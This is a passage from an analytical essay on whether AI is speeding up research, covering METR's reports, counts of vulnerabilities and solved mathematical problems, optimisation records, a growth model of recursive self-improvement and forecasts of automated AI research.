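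The fourth attempt produced a paper on why a method for detecting harmful prompts fails. A conference for papers written by AI accepted it along with 47 of the other 253 valid submissions. The human reviewer considered the paper technically sound but limited. People had helped edit it, partly to tone down overly optimistic claims.

These models date from 2025, so their failures are weak evidence about agents in late 2026. The Indian Express reported that METR, in its more recent November report, saw some signs at Anthropic that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. But according to McCandlish's summary, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

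### The public record of discoveries

If AI were speeding up research generally, public discoveries should also be arriving faster. Cunningham and Rush (2026) looked for this in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, an August note for METR. They collected records of how often people had found software vulnerabilities, solved listed mathematical problems or improved well-known algorithms, and checked whether each rate had changed around January 2026. They counted every discovery, whether or not anyone credited AI, so they did not have to decide how much AI had contributed to each one.

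Software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers can exploit, showed the clearest change:

| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Marked as found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

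The yearly rates assume that reports continue at the same pace for the rest of the year. Many of the new findings were minor. In cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, 12 of the 15 findings marked as AI-assisted had the lowest severity rating. One company that tracks attacks counted 10 per cent more exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the total number reported rose by 45 per cent. Attackers often exploit a vulnerability months after it is reported, so this gap may narrow.

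Cunningham and Rush found a probable acceleration in mathematics but had trouble measuring it. Monthly preprints in combinatorics rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but this may mostly reflect how easy it has become to write a paper. Lists of open problems are a better measure. Of the 100 problems on a list kept by the mathematician Ben Green, 13 had solutions dated between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. In the months after Green's December 2025 revision, AI helped to settle one more problem and half of another, and three mathematicians solved a third problem. For Paul Erdős's problems, the available dates often show when someone updated the website, not when the problem was solved.

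These counts largely predate the autumn and don't include the Navier–Stokes or Riemann results, which both concern problems on the Millennium list and Stephen Smale's similar list. Including them would strengthen the case for acceleration in mathematics.

The third group consists of seven records of optimisation, and none showed a clear change:

| Record | What it measures | Recent progress |
|---|---|---|
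| nanoGPT | Time to train a small language model | Regular gains since September 2025, five credited to AI |
| CIFAR-10 | Time to train an image classifier | AI cut the 2.59-second record by about 23% |
| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year, no change in pace |
| MIPLIB | Best known solutions to a library of planning problems | Largest gains in 2019 and 2020 |
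| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial program for such problems | Gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in 2022 to 2025 |
| Hutter Prize | Compression of a fixed text from Wikipedia | No new record since October 2023 |
| Matrix multiplication | Best proven limit on the number of operations for large matrices | From 2.3737 to 2.3713 since 2010 |

The flat result is weaker evidence than "seven out of seven" suggests. Gurobi publishes once a year and its figures end in 2025, so they can't show a change in 2026. Records for compression and matrix multiplication are broken so rarely that a few months without a new one mean little. Stockfish is the most useful for detecting a change because every new version plays 20,000 games, but it isn't clear how many people have tried to improve it with AI.

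The nanoGPT and CIFAR-10 records are the closest to real AI research. AI has set a record in one and contributed to the other, but its gains weren't unusually large. Cunningham and Rush call the lack of acceleration "somewhat of a puzzle", given how well LLMs do on individual optimisation problems. They suggest several possible explanations: people may have spent far more on searching for vulnerabilities, some subjects may suit LLMs better, some records may be better kept, or laboratories may keep their best discoveries secret.

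METR's later findings at Anthropic make secrecy a more plausible explanation. A company that finds a better way to train models has strong reason not to enter it in a public contest. Anthropic has also limited how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 helps with building frontier models, which could slow outsiders down. But secrecy can't explain why Stockfish didn't improve faster.

AI agents collected and analysed the data for the note. Cunningham and Rush checked the work but expect that mistakes remain. They also point out that most science can't be scored with a single number, and the records that can be scored tend to concern problems whose answers are easy to check. None of the records covers physics.

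### When a speed-up sustains itself

A temporary speed-up would be useful, but it wouldn't produce the runaway progress that some people forecast. Each improvement in AI has to bring the next one sooner, even though the easiest improvements come first. Economists describe this with a growth model:

improvement rate = *c* · *R*^*a* · *S*^(−*b*).

Here *S* is the quality of the software, such as how much capability it gets from a given amount of computing. The improvement rate is the percentage by which *S* grows each year. *R* is research effort, and *c* is a constant. The exponent *a* measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and *b* measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better.

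Suppose AI does all the research, so that *R* grows in proportion to *S*. The improvement rate is then proportional to *S*^(*a*−*b*), and progress accelerates only if *a* is greater than *b*. Take *b* = 1. If *a* = 1.2, every doubling of *S* raises the rate by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, and the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If *a* = 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. When the first doubling takes a year, the totals are:

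| Improvement in software | *a* = 1.2 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.9 years | 2 years | 2.1 years |
| 32-fold | 3.9 years | 5 years | 6.7 years |
| 1,024-fold | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Infinite | 7.7 years | never | never |

Real software can't become infinitely good, so the last row only shows where the model stops making sense. The first row matters more at present. Early on, a process that will keep accelerating looks almost the same as one that will slow down, and it is hard to tell them apart from a few years of benchmark scores.

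Limited computing power can make progress slow down even when *a* is greater than *b*. Suppose that research effort depends equally on AI labour, which grows with *S*, and on computing for experiments, which stays fixed. *R* then grows only as √*S*. With *a* = 1.2, the improvement rate is proportional to *S*^(0.6−1), so each doubling of *S* takes 1.32 times as long as the last. Progress would accelerate only if computing accounted for less than a sixth of research effort. In the extreme case, where more AI labour is useless without more experiments, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

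Better software and more chips could both loosen this limit. Better software can reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same processors can run more of them. That works if small experiments are good enough, which Gundlach's results put in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* considers the evidence for this loop stronger than the evidence for the software loop. The chip loop is also slower, because people have to build factories and power supplies. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

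The simple model also leaves out the time it takes to train, test and install a new AI model before it can help the researchers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, calls the time for one cycle of improvement the "generation time" and argues that it is pivotal. If each generation takes at least three months, for example, a year can contain at most four, however good the researchers are. Progress can still be faster than exponential, but it can't reach the vertical take-off in the table. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a similar delay, along with losses in turning better AI models into better research.

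### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They first estimated *a*/*b* from past trends. Algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year while research effort also roughly tripled, which gives a ratio of about 1. At that ratio, fully automated research would be on the borderline of sustaining itself, even before allowing for a shortage of computing.

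But AI doesn't yet do all the research, so they also needed to know how much a better model adds to research effort. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Making effective computing about 2.7 times larger, through better algorithms or more processors, has historically added 6.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if

(*a*/*b*) × (proportional gain in research effort per point) × 6.5 > 1,

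which requires each point to raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

The observed gain was smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, AI's effect on engineers' productivity was close to zero. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude. Since 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, each point corresponds to a productivity gain of about 9 per cent. On these figures, the loop had a little over half the strength it would need.

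Small changes in the inputs can reverse this conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year instead of three. With the same growth in research effort, *a*/*b* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7 per cent, below the observed 9 per cent. However, they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would be worth only about 4 per cent per point. They say their estimates are very uncertain and that the returns have probably been rising.

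METR's November report adds a hint that they have risen. The staff estimated 12 times, about double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. A real doubling would exceed the 15 per cent threshold if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher. Outsiders can't check this, and the estimates are weak evidence.

Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Noahpinion lists his main arguments: in OpenAI's data, AI automates only short stretches of research, each step forward takes more money and computing than the last, and AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's report has since weakened the last argument, but not the other two. Economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas likewise conclude that ideas in AI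 research are probably getting harder to find.

AI progress can also accelerate without a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three of four measures around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models were a change in method, and the benefits of that change may run out. Cunningham and colleagues warn of "growth spurts" for a similar reason. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, even a perfect optimiser can only double its speed. If AI improves one of two necessary parts of training, the other soon takes up most of the computing.

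Anthropic also kept adding chips during the period METR studied. An acceleration under those conditions is good evidence that AI speeds up research, but it can't show that progress would keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips.

### Forecasts

In August 2025 METR asked forecasters for the chance that growth in effective computing would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Most forecasts since then have predicted faster progress. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

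Many such forecasts extrapolate the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that this length grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026, and argues that much of AI research consists of tasks that take a few hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to do tasks that take a person weeks, if the trend holds. The trend is real, but it was measured mostly on software tasks, and a research project also requires deciding which experiments are worth running.

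METR's report led several forecasters to expect AI research to be automated sooner. They did so mostly because of one company's data, most of which they hadn't seen. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and says he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He thinks the forecasters were right to move their dates earlier, but worries that some are overreacting.

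### Two inferences about physics

The difficulty of physics doesn't rule out rapid self-improvement by AI systems, because improving a training method doesn't require calculating the band gap of every crystal to within 1 per cent. The theorems about electrons concern the worst cases of a different problem. Better algorithms have already greatly reduced the computing needed to train AI. According to one estimate, the computing needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles the mathematics at which AI suddenly became good, because persistence turns up many improvements that people had no time to try.

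The strongest reply comes from a September 2026 paper by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Clark and others. AI systems can be copied, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop the most advanced models. Years of progress might then take months or less. According to InfoCom, the paper also acknowledges that hardware limits, the difficulty of automating everything, and diminishing returns could slow or prevent this. The paper therefore shows that such rapid progress is possible but doesn't establish that it is likely. Hardware still puts a physical limit on self-improvement, because agents can run experiments only on chips that already exist.

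Cunningham and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that self-improvement would guarantee rapid progress in physics. The self-improvement loop needs only "narrow" abilities that help to improve AI, such as writing faster code and tuning training runs. These could grow explosively while the "broad" abilities that matter elsewhere grow slowly, perhaps for lack of data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that developers can generate unlimited practice problems in mathematics and coding, because a program can check the answers. An AI system's explanation of high-temperature superconductivity cannot be checked this way. Even with broad abilities, an AI system would still face laboratory delays that reasoning cannot remove.

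An advocate of the inference can answer, as Amodei does, that a much more capable system would get around many of these obstacles by designing simulations that need less computing power, choosing better experiments and making proposals good enough to justify hundreds of robotic laboratories. Skill at AI research might also carry over to other sciences, for instance if agents discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples. This is a strong argument for expecting some speed-up, particularly in theory and simulation, where AI systems have already advanced most, but it is much weaker for questions that need a new accelerator or decades of observations.
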